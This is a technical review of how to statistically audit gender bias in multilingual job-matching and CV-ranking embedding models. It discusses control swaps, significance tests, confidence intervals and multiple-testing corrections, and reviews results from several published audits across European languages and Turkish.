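The best-known tests of multilingual job matching don't measure how much results shift when a name or job title changes but its gender doesn't. García-Sardiña and colleagues compared only masculine with feminine titles, and they report average RBO scores without an interval or a significance test. TalentCLEF seems to have no control either. In the 2025 overview, Gasco and colleagues treat a low RBO as a sign that gender influences the results. In 2026, the organisers' baseline system averaged 0.785 when names and job titles changed. We can't tell how much of the shortfall from 1 is due to gender, because changing one male name to another, such as "Daniel" to "Javier", might also have produced a score well below 1.

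*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) uses a different control, a CV with no name, to test language models that rate CVs. One model rated an underqualified candidate lower when the CV had a name, whether a man's or a woman's. Comparing only the woman's version with the nameless one would have made this look like a penalty for women.

Running the same CV through the system twice is not an adequate control for an embedding model, which gives the same text practically the same embedding each time. Reruns are more useful when the system includes a language model whose answers vary. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgentFairBench* about a mistake they made with such reruns. They compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs, found a ratio of about 2.4 and read it as a substantial disparity. But the range of six random scores is on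 average 2.25 times the difference between two, so nearly all of that ratio was an artefact of comparing six scores with two. An audit that compares women and men of two origins has four groups, for which the factor is 1.82, so its control needs four groups too.

### Paired tests and independent observations

A paired test checks whether the differences within matched pairs favor one gender by more than chance would explain. Its p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if gender made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

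For a yes-or-no outcome such as reaching the top ten, the exact form of McNemar's test counts only the pairs with different outcomes. If gender is irrelevant, each of these pairs is like a coin toss. With ten such pairs, a split at least as uneven as nine to one has a probability of 2.1%, and one at least as uneven as eight to two has a probability of 10.9%. Only the nine-to-one split is significant at the usual 5% threshold.

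For rank shifts, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the same sums, $W^+$ and $W^-$, as the rank-biserial correlation (RBC). The earlier example with shifts of −8, −4, −1, 0 and +2 had a large RBC of −0.6, but its p-value is 0.375. Four non-zero shifts have only 16 possible combinations of plus and minus, and six of those are at least as lopsided as the one observed. Even if all four shifts had favoured the man, p would be 0.125.

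These tests assume that the observations are independent, and audits easily break that assumption. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, tested six multilingual embedding models by comparing men's and women's biographies within 28 professions. The first analysis counted every man–woman pair as a separate observation, up to 290 million pairs in one profession, even though each biography appeared in thousands of them. It gave a p-value of practically zero for a difference of 0.0046 in cosine similarity. Yadav replaced it with a Wilcoxon test on 28 observations, one score per profession.

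A tiny p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a gap, but it doesn't show that the measure is sound. In the corrected analysis, a model that Yadav trained to imitate another model's output looked more biased than its base model in all 28 professions, which gives the smallest p-value possible with 28 pairs. But when Yadav subtracted the average embedding from each text's embedding, which should not change how biased a model is, the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed.

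Names raise the same problem. An audit with 500 CVs but only three names per gender provides very little information about names. The gender labels can be shuffled among the six names in only 20 ways, so even if all three women's names scored below all three men's, the two-sided p-value would be 0.1. Using four names per gender reduces the lowest possible p-value to 0.029, and using five reduces it to 0.008.

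Auditors also need to keep the pairs intact. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested language models that rate applications. In one side experiment, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the two groups had been given different applications. When the analysis compared ratings of the same applications, the difference was 0.01. An auditor can make the same mistake by dropping one version of a CV because the system failed to process it, but keeping the other version.

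### Intervals

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible sizes for the gap, which is more useful than a p-value alone. The bootstrap is a simple way to calculate one for almost any metric:

1. Draw CVs at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the metric on this new set, keeping both versions of each CV together.
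3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

When resampling the data to estimate the uncertainty in a gap, the auditor should draw independent units. If each CV is tested against 50 vacancies, the auditor should draw the CV with all 50 of its results. The Spanish, German and French versions of a job title should also stay together, because they are translations of the same English title. Keeping them together matters most when the auditor compares the gap between languages.

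Intervals also depend on whether the pairs are independent. For GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 1.92 percentage points in favour of men, Gao and colleagues give an interval of 1.71 to 2.13. The standard formula gives exactly this range if all 48,048 pairs are independent. If names or CVs recur across pairs, the true interval is wider. It would probably still exclude zero here, but it might not for a smaller gap.

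Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of fairness in hiring tools and found that 21 of 28 reported results had no estimate of variability. An average can also hide large differences between vacancies. If selection-rate ratios average 0.85 across vacancies and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 16% of vacancies fall below 0.8. With a standard deviation of 0.15, about 37% do.

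They then reanalysed data from Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 experiment with name-swapped CVs. The published example compares white men with Black men under one embedding model, GritLM, so it does not measure gender bias, but the method would work just as well for comparing women with men. For each ranking, they calculated the selection-rate ratio for the top 50 candidates. The mean ratio was 0.763, with a bootstrap interval of 0.759 to 0.768. Individual ratios ranged from 0.042 to 1.

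The narrow interval describes only the mean ratio, and an applicant to a particular job could face almost any ratio. The interval may also be too narrow, because the rankings share names, CVs and job descriptions, so they aren't independent.

### The dispute over thresholds

Wilson and colleagues counted a ranking as harmful if its ratio was below 0.8, the figure from the four-fifths rule, and found harm in 55.4% of cases. With a threshold of 0.666, they found harm in 20.7%. They point out that no empirical evidence shows 0.8 to be a better threshold than 0.7 or 0.9, and they treat the whole range between the two results as uncertain.

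Both percentages should be compared with the rate expected by chance. Suppose a system fills 50 places at random from two large groups of equal size. It will rarely pick exactly 25 from each, and because the ratio divides the smaller number by the larger, any imbalance pushes it below 1. The ratio averages 0.81 and falls below 0.8 in 48% of draws, or in 32% if each group has only 50 candidates. The 55.4% is therefore less striking than it looks, and it also includes rankings in which Black men did better. The 2024 study's tests of which group the models preferred are better evidence of racial bias. An auditor who uses this ratio for gender should calculate the rate expected by chance for the actual group sizes and report how often each gender was selected at the lower rate.

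The threshold of 0.666 has a problem of its own. Wilson and colleagues derive it from the claim that 20 against 30 is the smallest significant split among 50 selected candidates. Whether that is true depends on how many candidates each group had, which their explanation leaves unclear. With $n$ candidates per group, the usual chi-square statistic for a split of 20 against 30 is

$$\chi^2=\frac{2}{1-25/n}$$

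and the result is significant if it exceeds 3.84.

| Candidates per group | Chi-square for 20 against 30 | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.33 | Yes |
| 50 | 4.00 | Yes |
| 80 | 2.91 | No |
| Not considered: 50 selections against an even split | 2.00 | No |

The claim holds with 40 candidates per group, since a split of 21 against 29 would not be significant. But 40 can't be the right number if the two groups filled all 50 places, because each group would then have at least ten places and the ratio could not fall below 0.25. The lowest ratio in the data is 0.042, which matches a split of 2 against 48. If the test compares the 50 selections with an even split, the smallest significant gap is 18 against 32, a ratio of 0.56. Using that threshold could lower the 20.7% but not raise it.

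Statistical significance is a poor definition of harm because it depends on sample size. Under the same even-split test, a ratio of 0.94 would be significant among 5,000 selections, but a ratio of 0.6 would not be significant among 50. It is better to decide how large a loss matters before looking at the results, such as two shortlist places per hundred women, and to test separately whether the loss is real.

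### Correcting for many tests

An audit of four languages, nine occupations and three models involves 108 tests. Even if there were no bias, about five would be significant at the 5% level. Yadav ran 24 tests on stereotypes without correcting for multiple testing and found six significant results, where chance alone would produce about one. Yadav therefore gave more weight to patterns that recurred across models than to any single result.

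The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. It guards against even one false alarm but misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that the auditor reports as significant. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the one in position $i$ with $0.05\,i/m$, and accepts everything down to the last one that is small enough. Here are five invented results:

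| Language | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Significant uncorrected | Bonferroni (0.01) | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spanish | 0.018 | 0.02 | Yes | No | Yes |
| French | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Portuguese | 0.041 | 0.04 | Yes | No | No |
| English | 0.300 | 0.05 | No | No | No |

The auditor should choose the tests in advance and report all of them. Otherwise, the auditor can easily run 108 tests, publish the three most interesting results, and apply a multiple-comparisons correction for three tests instead of 108.

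### Pooled results and the pymetrics study

Pooling all the data into one test avoids the need for a multiple-testing correction, but it can hide bias. The best evidence is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study of about 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applications went through pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. The study therefore covers game-based assessments, not CVs or embeddings, but its lesson about pooling applies to any system that serves many vacancies.

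Across all positions, the system recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The company's researchers had earlier published a similar pooled result. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They flagged a position only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 10.6% of positions disadvantaged Black applicants, and these positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a system that looks fair on average because it often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs, even though it rarely recommends them for finance jobs.

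The study found much less evidence of gender bias. Overall, the system recommended 55.1% of women and 55.7% of men. It disadvantaged women in 17 positions (1.75% of those tested) and men in one. Those 17 positions received 0.56% of women's applications. About half of all applicants had no recorded gender, so the study may have missed some affected positions.

The correction made a large difference for some groups. It reduced the share of positions found to disadvantage Hispanic applicants from 6.1% to 0.8%. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much in law, because a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer.

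Pooling can also have the opposite effect and make a small bias significant. Seshadri and colleagues tested whether the top CVs were evenly spread across four groups defined by race and gender. On average, 3.7% of individual job ads failed the test, but when they pooled the ads within each occupation, 30.7% of occupations failed. They attribute the higher failure rate mainly to the larger samples. An auditor should therefore report the pooled gap with its interval, followed by the results for each language and occupation.

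### When the test finds no gap

A result that isn't significant can mean that the system is fair or that the audit was too small to tell. The interval helps to distinguish these cases. Suppose the auditor has decided that a loss of two shortlist places per hundred women would matter:

| 95% interval for places lost per 100 women | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 3 to 7 | A real gap, large enough to matter |
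| 0.3 to 1.2 | A real gap, too small to matter by this standard |
| −0.8 to 1.1 | No gap large enough to matter |
| −4 to 6 | The audit is too small to tell |

Vohra and Ravikiran used this approach for race. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, further data let them rule out a ranking penalty of 0.067 places, the largest that an earlier study had reported. They could not rule it out in lending or medical triage, because their tests could detect only gaps of at least 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage.

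They also planted gaps in the triage rankings to test whether their analysis would detect them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but for a gap of 0.10 the interval included zero. An auditor of an embedding system can run the same test by subtracting, for example, 0.005 from the match score of every feminine CV and rerunning the whole analysis. If the analysis doesn't detect the planted penalty, the audit can't rule out a real one of the same size.

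## What tests show in different languages and across languages

In four public tests, researchers changed the gender of job titles or CVs in several languages and measured how the rankings changed. In Spanish, German and French, the feminine version did worse more often than the masculine one, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. It is much harder to tell which language has the most bias, because the researchers changed different gender signals and did not check all their translations equally well.

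### Job titles in four languages

García-Sardiña and colleagues tested five freely available models. They gave each model the feminine and masculine forms of the same job title and compared the two lists of jobs, using a version of rank-biased overlap (RBO) in which two randomly ordered lists score about 0.5. Each cell in the table shows the average score when the listed jobs had masculine titles, followed by the average when they had feminine titles.

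| Model | German | Spanish | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5, base | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.87 |
| Multilingual E5, large | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.87 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, large | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
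| MiniLM | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.95 |

The lowest score, 0.83 for E5-base in German, is about two-thirds of the way from the score for a random order to the score for an identical one. Both E5 models score 0.03 to 0.06 lower in every language when the listed jobs have feminine titles, while the other three models' scores change by less than 0.01. MiniLM's rankings are the steadiest on average but also the worst, with a mean average precision (MAP) of 0.338 with masculine titles, compared with 0.390 for E5-large.

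With masculine titles, German seems to be the most affected language and French the least. But this order could simply reflect the neutral queries, which always score 1 and are far more common in French than in German. If the published averages include these queries, we can work out what the gendered pairs alone must have scored:

| Language | Published average, masculine titles, five models | Gendered pairs only |
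|---|---|---|
| French | 0.936 | 0.890 |
| Portuguese | 0.926 | 0.897 |
| Spanish | 0.917 | 0.893 |
| German | 0.907 | 0.902 |

French, which ranked first, and German, which ranked last, swap places. The same calculation with feminine titles also puts German first and French last. It is unclear whether the averages include neutral queries, so they are not good evidence that the models are more biased in one language than in another.

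The MAP scores help to answer a different question. A feminine query might do worse only because its ending differs from those of the masculine titles in the corpus. In that case, feminine queries should lose against masculine titles and win by about the same amount against feminine ones. Let $\Delta_M$ be the feminine queries' MAP minus the masculine queries' MAP when the corpus has masculine titles, and $\Delta_F$ the same difference when it has feminine titles. We can then separate an advantage from matching genders, $a$, from a disadvantage that feminine queries have in both cases, $g$:

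$$a=\frac{\Delta_F-\Delta_M}{2},\qquad g=-\frac{\Delta_M+\Delta_F}{2}$$

Averaging García-Sardiña and colleagues' scores over the five models gives:

| Language | $\Delta_M$ | $\Delta_F$ | Matching advantage $a$ | Feminine disadvantage $g$ | Comparisons in which masculine queries did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | −0.025 | +0.021 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 6 of 10 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.004 | 0.009 | 9 of 10 |
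| French | −0.014 | −0.017 | −0.001 | 0.016 | 10 of 10 |
| Portuguese | −0.001 | −0.007 | −0.003 | 0.004 | 8 of 10 |

In Spanish, matching genders accounts for nearly the whole effect. Feminine queries did better against feminine titles in four of the five models, with E5-large as the exception. In French, matching genders made almost no difference, and feminine queries did worse than masculine ones with every model and both sets of titles. In German, feminine queries did even worse against feminine titles than against masculine ones, which agreement between word endings can't explain. This result came mostly from the two E5 models, whose gaps were 0.030 and 0.028.

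The models may appear fairer in Spanish because it is the only language in which people corrected the translations. If Google Translate chose an odd word more often for "She is" than for "He is", the feminine queries would do worse in the other three languages even with an unbiased model. All five models also received the same queries, so the comparisons are not independent. A German or French speaker could settle much of this by correcting the titles and running the test again.

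### Results from the TalentCLEF competitions

The 2025 edition of TalentCLEF is less open to this objection because professional linguists translated its job titles. In the gender test, Gasco and colleagues report RBO scores from 0.74 to 1.00 for 13 entries in Spanish and German. A team called NT had the lowest score, in German, and all the other teams scored at least 0.89 in both languages. NT had a language model write a description of each job before matching, so its descriptions of the masculine and feminine titles may have differed in ways unrelated to gender.

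Rankings did not seem consistently less steady in German than in Spanish. Seven entries had steadier rankings in Spanish, four had steadier rankings in German, and two scored exactly 1 in both. One of the four that were steadier in German has the same scores as the organisers' baseline throughout, so it adds no separate evidence.

Gasco and colleagues report RBO in three settings for the whole CVs of the 2026 edition. The averages below are for the same 12 entries.

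| Vacancy and CVs | Average RBO | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English vacancy, English CVs | 0.888 | 0.758 | 0.993 |
| Spanish vacancy, Spanish CVs | 0.883 | 0.745 | 0.989 |
| English vacancy, Spanish CVs | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.989 |

Rankings were less stable in cross-lingual matching than in English-only matching for all 12 entries, and less stable than in Spanish-only matching for ten. The two exceptions differed by only 0.0001 and 0.0002. This is fairly strong evidence that rankings change more when the vacancy and the CVs are in different languages, at least for English and Spanish.

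Lower ranking stability across languages is weak evidence that crossing languages increases gender bias. A system that matches English to Spanish less accurately may separate candidates by smaller margins, so any small edit would reorder more of them. The scores are consistent with this. Among the five teams and the baseline that appear under the same submission number in all three settings, those that lost more accuracy (MAP) generally lost more stability (RBO). DevoMatcher's MAP fell from an average of 0.60 within one language to 0.53 across languages, and its RBO fell from 0.93 to 0.87. HR_NLP's MAP and RBO both fell by less than 0.01. Adding same-gender name swaps to the cross-lingual test would show how much of the extra reordering is due to gender.

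### Names and grammar

The average steadiness of English and Spanish rankings differs by only about 0.006, although we might expect English rankings to be much steadier because English job titles rarely show gender. English was steadier in eight of the 12 entries. If the two languages were equally steady, a split at least that uneven would occur about 39% of the time.

The likely reason is that the test also changed names. The name is often the only gender signal in an English CV, so name changes probably caused most of the movement in the English rankings. Also changing the job titles in Spanish CVs seems to have added little. The systems may not be very sensitive to gendered titles in a long CV, or changing the name may have already shifted the close scores so much that further edits made little difference.

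These results don't show that the systems prefer men's or women's names, because TalentCLEF has no same-gender control swaps and RBO doesn't show which gender is ranked lower.

Jouanneau and colleagues changed pronouns and grammar but not names, so their test indirectly checks whether English rankings respond mainly to names. In English, none of their 11 models moved profiles by more than 0.63 places on average, and the top ten never changed. The profiles and metrics differ from TalentCLEF's, but the contrast is what we would expect if names matter most in English. Hiding names from the matching model may therefore remove most of the effect in English but much less of it in French or German.

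### Freelancer profiles in five languages

Jouanneau and colleagues' test best shows how grammatical gender affects candidate search. They generated 4,019 profiles based on patterns in data from the freelance marketplace Malt. For 669 of these, a language model wrote a version in the other gender, and a person reviewed the result. For example, "un consultant expérimenté" (an experienced consultant) became "une consultante expérimentée". The 669 profiles cover 134 occupations in five languages, or about 134 pairs per language.

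They ranked the profiles for 200 project briefs, in which clients describe the work they need, and for 200 short search queries. The next table shows the results for the project briefs for seven of the 11 models. Quality is normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) over the top ten, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most suitable profiles are nearer the top. Each of the last three columns gives values for French, Spanish and German, in that order. A low IoU@10 means gender often determined whether a profile reached the top ten, and a negative rank-biserial correlation (RBC) means the changes in rank favoured the masculine version.

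| Model | Quality | IoU@10 | RBC | Average change in rank, in places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5, base | 0.47 | 0.20 / 0.41 / 0.25 | −0.99 / −0.98 / −0.97 | 525 / 471 / 442 |
| E5, large | 0.53 | 0.14 / 0.41 / 0.50 | −0.96 / −0.90 / −0.87 | 431 / 341 / 296 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.53 | 0.59 / 0.64 / 0.61 | −0.36 / −0.29 / −0.53 | 152 / 163 / 176 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | 0.60 | 0.42 / 0.44 / 0.74 | −0.82 / −0.78 / −0.70 | 198 / 205 / 168 |
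| PPLX Embed, 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.54 / 0.46 / 0.73 | −0.24 / −0.11 / −0.03 | 122 / 109 / 97 |
| Qwen3 Embedding, 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.83 / 0.80 / 0.72 | −0.22 / −0.21 / −0.46 | 106 / 80 / 123 |
| Arctic Embed v2, large | 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.53 / 0.73 | −0.04 / +0.12 / −0.10 | 114 / 121 / 113 |

The E5 models ranked the masculine version higher very consistently. Their scores also fell the most with feminine titles in García-Sardiña and colleagues' test. Two research teams using different texts and metrics therefore found E5 unusually sensitive to grammatical gender. This matters because many matching systems use E5.

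The RBC for briefs favoured the masculine version in 26 of 33 results across the 11 models and three languages. All seven exceptions came from the Arctic Embed family, and several were close to zero. The original small, medium and large Arctic models focus on English, so Jouanneau and colleagues warn that stable results in other languages may reflect poor handling of grammar rather than fairness. The small model scored a perfect 1.00 for IoU@10 in Spanish, although it moved Spanish profiles by 100 places on average.

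Arctic Embed v2 had the highest matching quality for briefs and showed little preference for either gender, so better matching did not require more bias. But its rankings were unstable. Of the Spanish profiles that reached the top ten in the masculine or feminine version, only 53% did so in both. An employer using it would probably not disadvantage women as a group on this measure, but some candidates would lose a place in the top ten because of a feminine ending and others because of a masculine one.

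Model size was a poor guide to bias too. BGE-M3, PPLX Embed, Qwen3 Embedding and E5-large all have roughly 560 to 600 million parameters, but their German RBCs range from −0.03 to −0.87. The type of query also changed the results. With E5-large in French, the RBC was −0.56 for short queries and −0.96 for briefs. Qwen3 Embedding slightly favoured the feminine version for short French and Spanish queries but the masculine version for briefs. An auditor should therefore test the kind of query that recruiters enter.

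The results for the top ten are less certain than those for direction. Only about one profile in 30 has a second version in any given language, so few of these profiles would reach a top ten, and scores such as 0.14 or 0.20 may depend on a handful of cases. Jouanneau and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling the queries but not the profiles, so the intervals don't reflect how much the results might change with other candidates.

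The test also lacks a control edit, such as replacing several words in each profile without changing its gender. Changing the gender of a French profile alters many words, so part of a 100-place move could be ordinary sensitivity to edits. Such sensitivity is a less convincing explanation for why E5 almost always favors the masculine version, unless the rewriting made feminine profiles systematically less natural. That could happen if most of the originals were masculine, because most of the rewritten profiles would then be feminine.

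Dutch rankings did not change, to two decimal places, in any of the 11 models. Jouanneau and colleagues suggest that Dutch marks gender less in its grammar and that its professional vocabulary has become more neutral, so the two versions of a profile were probably almost the same text. The Dutch result therefore provides very little evidence of how the models treat women with Dutch names.

### Rare feminine forms and word splitting

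The most plausible general cause of a feminine disadvantage is that feminine job titles appear less often in training data. In German press texts, feminine forms made up only about 8% of the nouns that refer to people, and nouns with one form for everyone made up about 27%, according to *Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language* (2024).

Web biographies show a similar imbalance. For *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2020), Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues collected biographies by searching for sentences that name a person and an occupation. They found 1.2 men for every woman in English, 2.5 in French, 2.7 in Spanish and 3.5 in German. A model trained on such texts has fewer chances to learn what a feminine job title means, so it may place the title further from the right jobs.

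But rarity doesn't explain the differences between languages very well. In García-Sardiña and colleagues' test, feminine queries had the largest general disadvantage in French and the smallest in Spanish, although the biographies in the two languages have similar ratios of men to women. Jouanneau and colleagues found larger changes in French than in German with E5-base, and the reverse with E5-small. Translation quality and the details of each model's training may matter more.

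Word splitting is a related explanation. Language models divide rare words into pieces, so "doctor" may be one unit but "doctora" two. *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in machine translation from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew. Native speakers translated 40 occupations, producing 45 to 67 pairs of masculine and feminine words per language. Feminine words split into more pieces than masculine ones, but the difference was smaller in Spanish, where the feminine ending often replaces the masculine one instead of adding to it.

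Words that split into more pieces tended to be translated less accurately. However, rare words split more and also give the model less to learn from. After accounting for how often each word appeared in a sample of the training data, Eluz and colleagues found no significant link between splitting and accuracy in any of the three languages. The test used so few words that it could have missed a modest effect.

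They then tried changing each factor. Further training on equal numbers of "He is the…" and "She is the…" sentences reduced the models' preference for masculine forms. Adding the job titles to the vocabulary as whole words gave only a slight further improvement in German, widened the gender gap in Spanish and Hebrew, and made translations worse. Rarity therefore seems to matter more than splitting, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a job-matching model.

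An auditor who can't see the training data can still learn from how the system splits job titles into pieces. Eluz and colleagues found that the number of pieces gives a good estimate of how unequally the masculine and feminine forms appeared in training. Counting the pieces in each pair of job titles takes a few minutes, and it makes sense to test pairs with a large difference first.

### Masculine defaults in job data

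Developers often adapt a general model to recruitment by training it on lists of related job titles. If those lists contain only masculine titles, this training would not help the model with feminine forms. The organisers of TalentCLEF 2025 took their training pairs from ESCO, the European Union's classification of occupations and skills, and many teams used those pairs. JobBERT-V3's developers used machine-translated titles, and their published German and Spanish examples are masculine.

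There is little direct evidence that training on job data made the rankings more biased. The two teams with the highest MAP in Spanish and German, AlexU-NLP and TechWolf, both trained their models on job data. Their average RBO scores were 0.976 and 0.971, compared with 0.915 for the organisers' baseline. Training on job data was therefore associated with more consistent rankings, although the teams' systems also differed in other ways.

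The effect probably depends on how the training data present the two forms. A model trained on a list that gives "abogado" and "abogada" as names for the same occupation would learn to place them close together, while a list with only "abogado" would add information about lawyers but leave the feminine form as rare as before. An auditor with access to the training data should count how many occupations have both forms.

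### Bias carried from one language to another

Older research on word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers, suggests another reason why cross-lingual matching could favour one gender. Researchers trained embeddings separately for each language, then rotated one language's embeddings to line up with another's. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2019) found that the English word "lawyer" was closer to the masculine Spanish "abogado" than to the feminine "abogada".

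One study used analogies to measure the difference between masculine and feminine words. In one analogy, "good" is to "doctor" as the feminine "buena" is to a missing Spanish word, and the correct answer is "doctora". Each analogy's score is 1 divided by the correct word's place in the ranking of possible answers, so first place scores 1 and fifth place scores 0.2. Across 406 Spanish analogies, the average score was 0.69 for masculine answers and 0.21 for feminine ones. In French, the averages were 0.65 and 0.17.

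English occupation words carry gender stereotypes, so they were not always closer to the masculine Spanish form when the two languages' embeddings were aligned. "Nurse" was closer to the feminine "enfermera" than to "enfermero". When Zhou and colleagues reduced the gender bias in the English embeddings before aligning the languages, masculine forms were generally closer. Without that step, an English vacancy could favour Spanish-speaking women for a nursing job and men for a legal one. These effects could cancel out in an average, so an auditor of a cross-lingual system should report the direction of the gap for each occupation.

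Zhao and colleagues tested whether gender bias in Spanish word embeddings depends on the language they are aligned to. They measured how far each masculine job word was from words such as "he", and how far its feminine form was from words such as "she". The difference between the two distances, averaged over 257 pairs of job words, was 0.080 in the original Spanish embeddings, 0.089 after alignment to English, and 0.063 after alignment to German.

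The language to which Spanish embeddings were aligned affected the gender gap in a program trained to predict people's occupations from Spanish biographies with names and pronouns removed. The program's accuracy for men and women in the same occupation differed by an average of 6.6 percentage points with the original embeddings, 7.1 with those aligned to English and 5.5 with those aligned to German.

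These results are mainly of historical interest to auditors, because developers now usually train multilingual embedding models on all their languages together, with no separate alignment step in which they could choose German instead of English. Zhao and colleagues did test one model trained this way, multilingual BERT. Its accuracy gap between men and women was larger when it first learned the task from English biographies than when it learned from the target language alone. The gap rose from 4.2 to 5.5 points in Spanish and from 4.9 to 7.5 in German, but only from 8.8 to 9.0 in French. The comparison is rough because the experiments may have covered different occupations, but it suggests that an English-trained matching model needs a separate gender test in every language in which an employer uses it.

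### Genderless and non-European languages

The four matching tests compare genders only in European languages, none of which is genderless. TalentCLEF 2025 also had a Chinese track, which nine teams entered, but its gender test covered only Spanish and German. Jouanneau and colleagues' profiles come mainly from white-collar technology work, so their results may not apply to warehouse or care jobs, even in French or German.

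The available evidence for Turkish concerns associations inside language models, not rankings of candidates. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models*, Caglidil, Ostendorff and Rehm (2024) translated and adapted 37 association tests and ran them on seven older models. The tests checked, for instance, whether men's names were closer to words about careers and women's names closer to words about family. Several models showed such associations, so embeddings can be gendered even in a language without grammatical gender, such as Turkish.

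In the four models trained only on Turkish, the associations appeared with names but not with words such as "boys" and "girls". In the multilingual models, they appeared with such words but not with names. Traditional religious names often produced stronger associations than a mix of traditional and modern names. In one test of whether models link women engineers with incompetence, the effect size for a large Turkish model was 0.42 with mixed names and 0.50 with religious names.

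Some of these findings look unreliable. Running 37 tests on seven models gives 259 results, and about 13 of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance. One version of multilingual BERT showed a strong bias in a test of likeability with the mixed names but not with the religious ones, while a version that ignores capital letters showed the opposite pattern. Caglidil and colleagues themselves doubt whether the method suits models that interpret words in context.

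The most useful test for a Turkish matching system would change only the name, include both traditional and modern names, and use same-gender swaps as a control. If the system translates Turkish CVs before ranking them, the auditor should also read the translations. In an example from Caglidil and colleagues, Google Translate turned two sentences with the same genderless pronoun into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse".

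## What audits of CV ranking by embedding models have found

Adding a name or a single gendered word to an English CV can change its ranking, but the results of audits differ on which gender benefits. The headline result of the best-known audit is a preference for men, but most of its more detailed results show a preference for women. Almost all the evidence comes from tests of public models, not of the systems employers use.

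### Wilson and Caliskan's test with names

Wilson and Caliskan collected 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions in English from public datasets. They covered nine occupations, including accountants, engineers, designers and secondary school teachers. The test had four steps:

1. Put a name at the top of each CV. There were 20 first names each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American.
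2. Embed the CVs and job descriptions with three models: E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral.
3. Rank the CVs from the matching occupation for each job description, averaging the cosine similarity over ten wordings of the search instruction.
4. Select the top 10% and use a chi-square test to check whether each group has its fair share of the places.

Each comparison has 27 tests, one for each combination of the three models and nine occupations. The models are not fully independent, because all three build on the language model Mistral-7B, and SFR-Embedding-Mistral is a further-trained version of the E5 model. They were the best open retrieval models of their size in April 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

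A significant result in this test doesn't have to mean a large effect, because each CV is ranked against 79 copies of itself under other names, unlike in a normal shortlist. The 20 teachers' CVs produce 1,600 versions, so the top 10% has 160 places. If names barely affected the scores, all 80 versions of each of the two best CVs would fill those places, and men and women would have exactly 80 each. But with 22 human resources CVs, the top 10% has 176 places. That leaves 16 places for the 80 versions of the third-best CV, and even a tiny effect of the name decides which versions get them.

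The table shows how many of the 27 tests significantly favoured each group.

| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men and all women | 14 (51.9%) | 3 (11.1%) | 10 |
| White men and white women | 5 (18.5%) | 7 (25.9%) | 15 |
| Black men and Black women | 4 (14.8%) | 18 (66.7%) | 5 |
| White women and Black women | 13 (48.1%) | 7 (25.9%) | 7 |
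| White men and Black men | 27 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

These percentages are shares of tests, not of candidates. Wilson and Caliskan found that CVs with Black men's names were selected significantly more often than those with Black women's names in 14.8% of the tests, although their 2025 summary describes the men's CVs as being selected "only 14.8% of the time" compared with the women's. The abstract of their paper as published in October 2024 gives the same main figures as the earlier version, including the 11.1% for women.

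### Why the pooled result points the other way

Men can do better overall even when women do better among both white and Black candidates, because the tests use different cut-offs. The pooled test selects the top 10% of all CVs, while the test for white candidates selects the top 10% of white candidates' CVs. Since white names generally scored higher, the pooled shortlist includes more than 10% of white candidates' CVs and less than 10% of Black candidates' CVs.

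Here is an invented example with 100 CVs in each group. Each within-race test has 20 places, and the pooled test has 40.

| Group | Places in the within-race test | Places in the pooled test |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 20 |
| White women | 11 | 14 |
| Black men | 8 | 2 |
| Black women | 12 | 4 |

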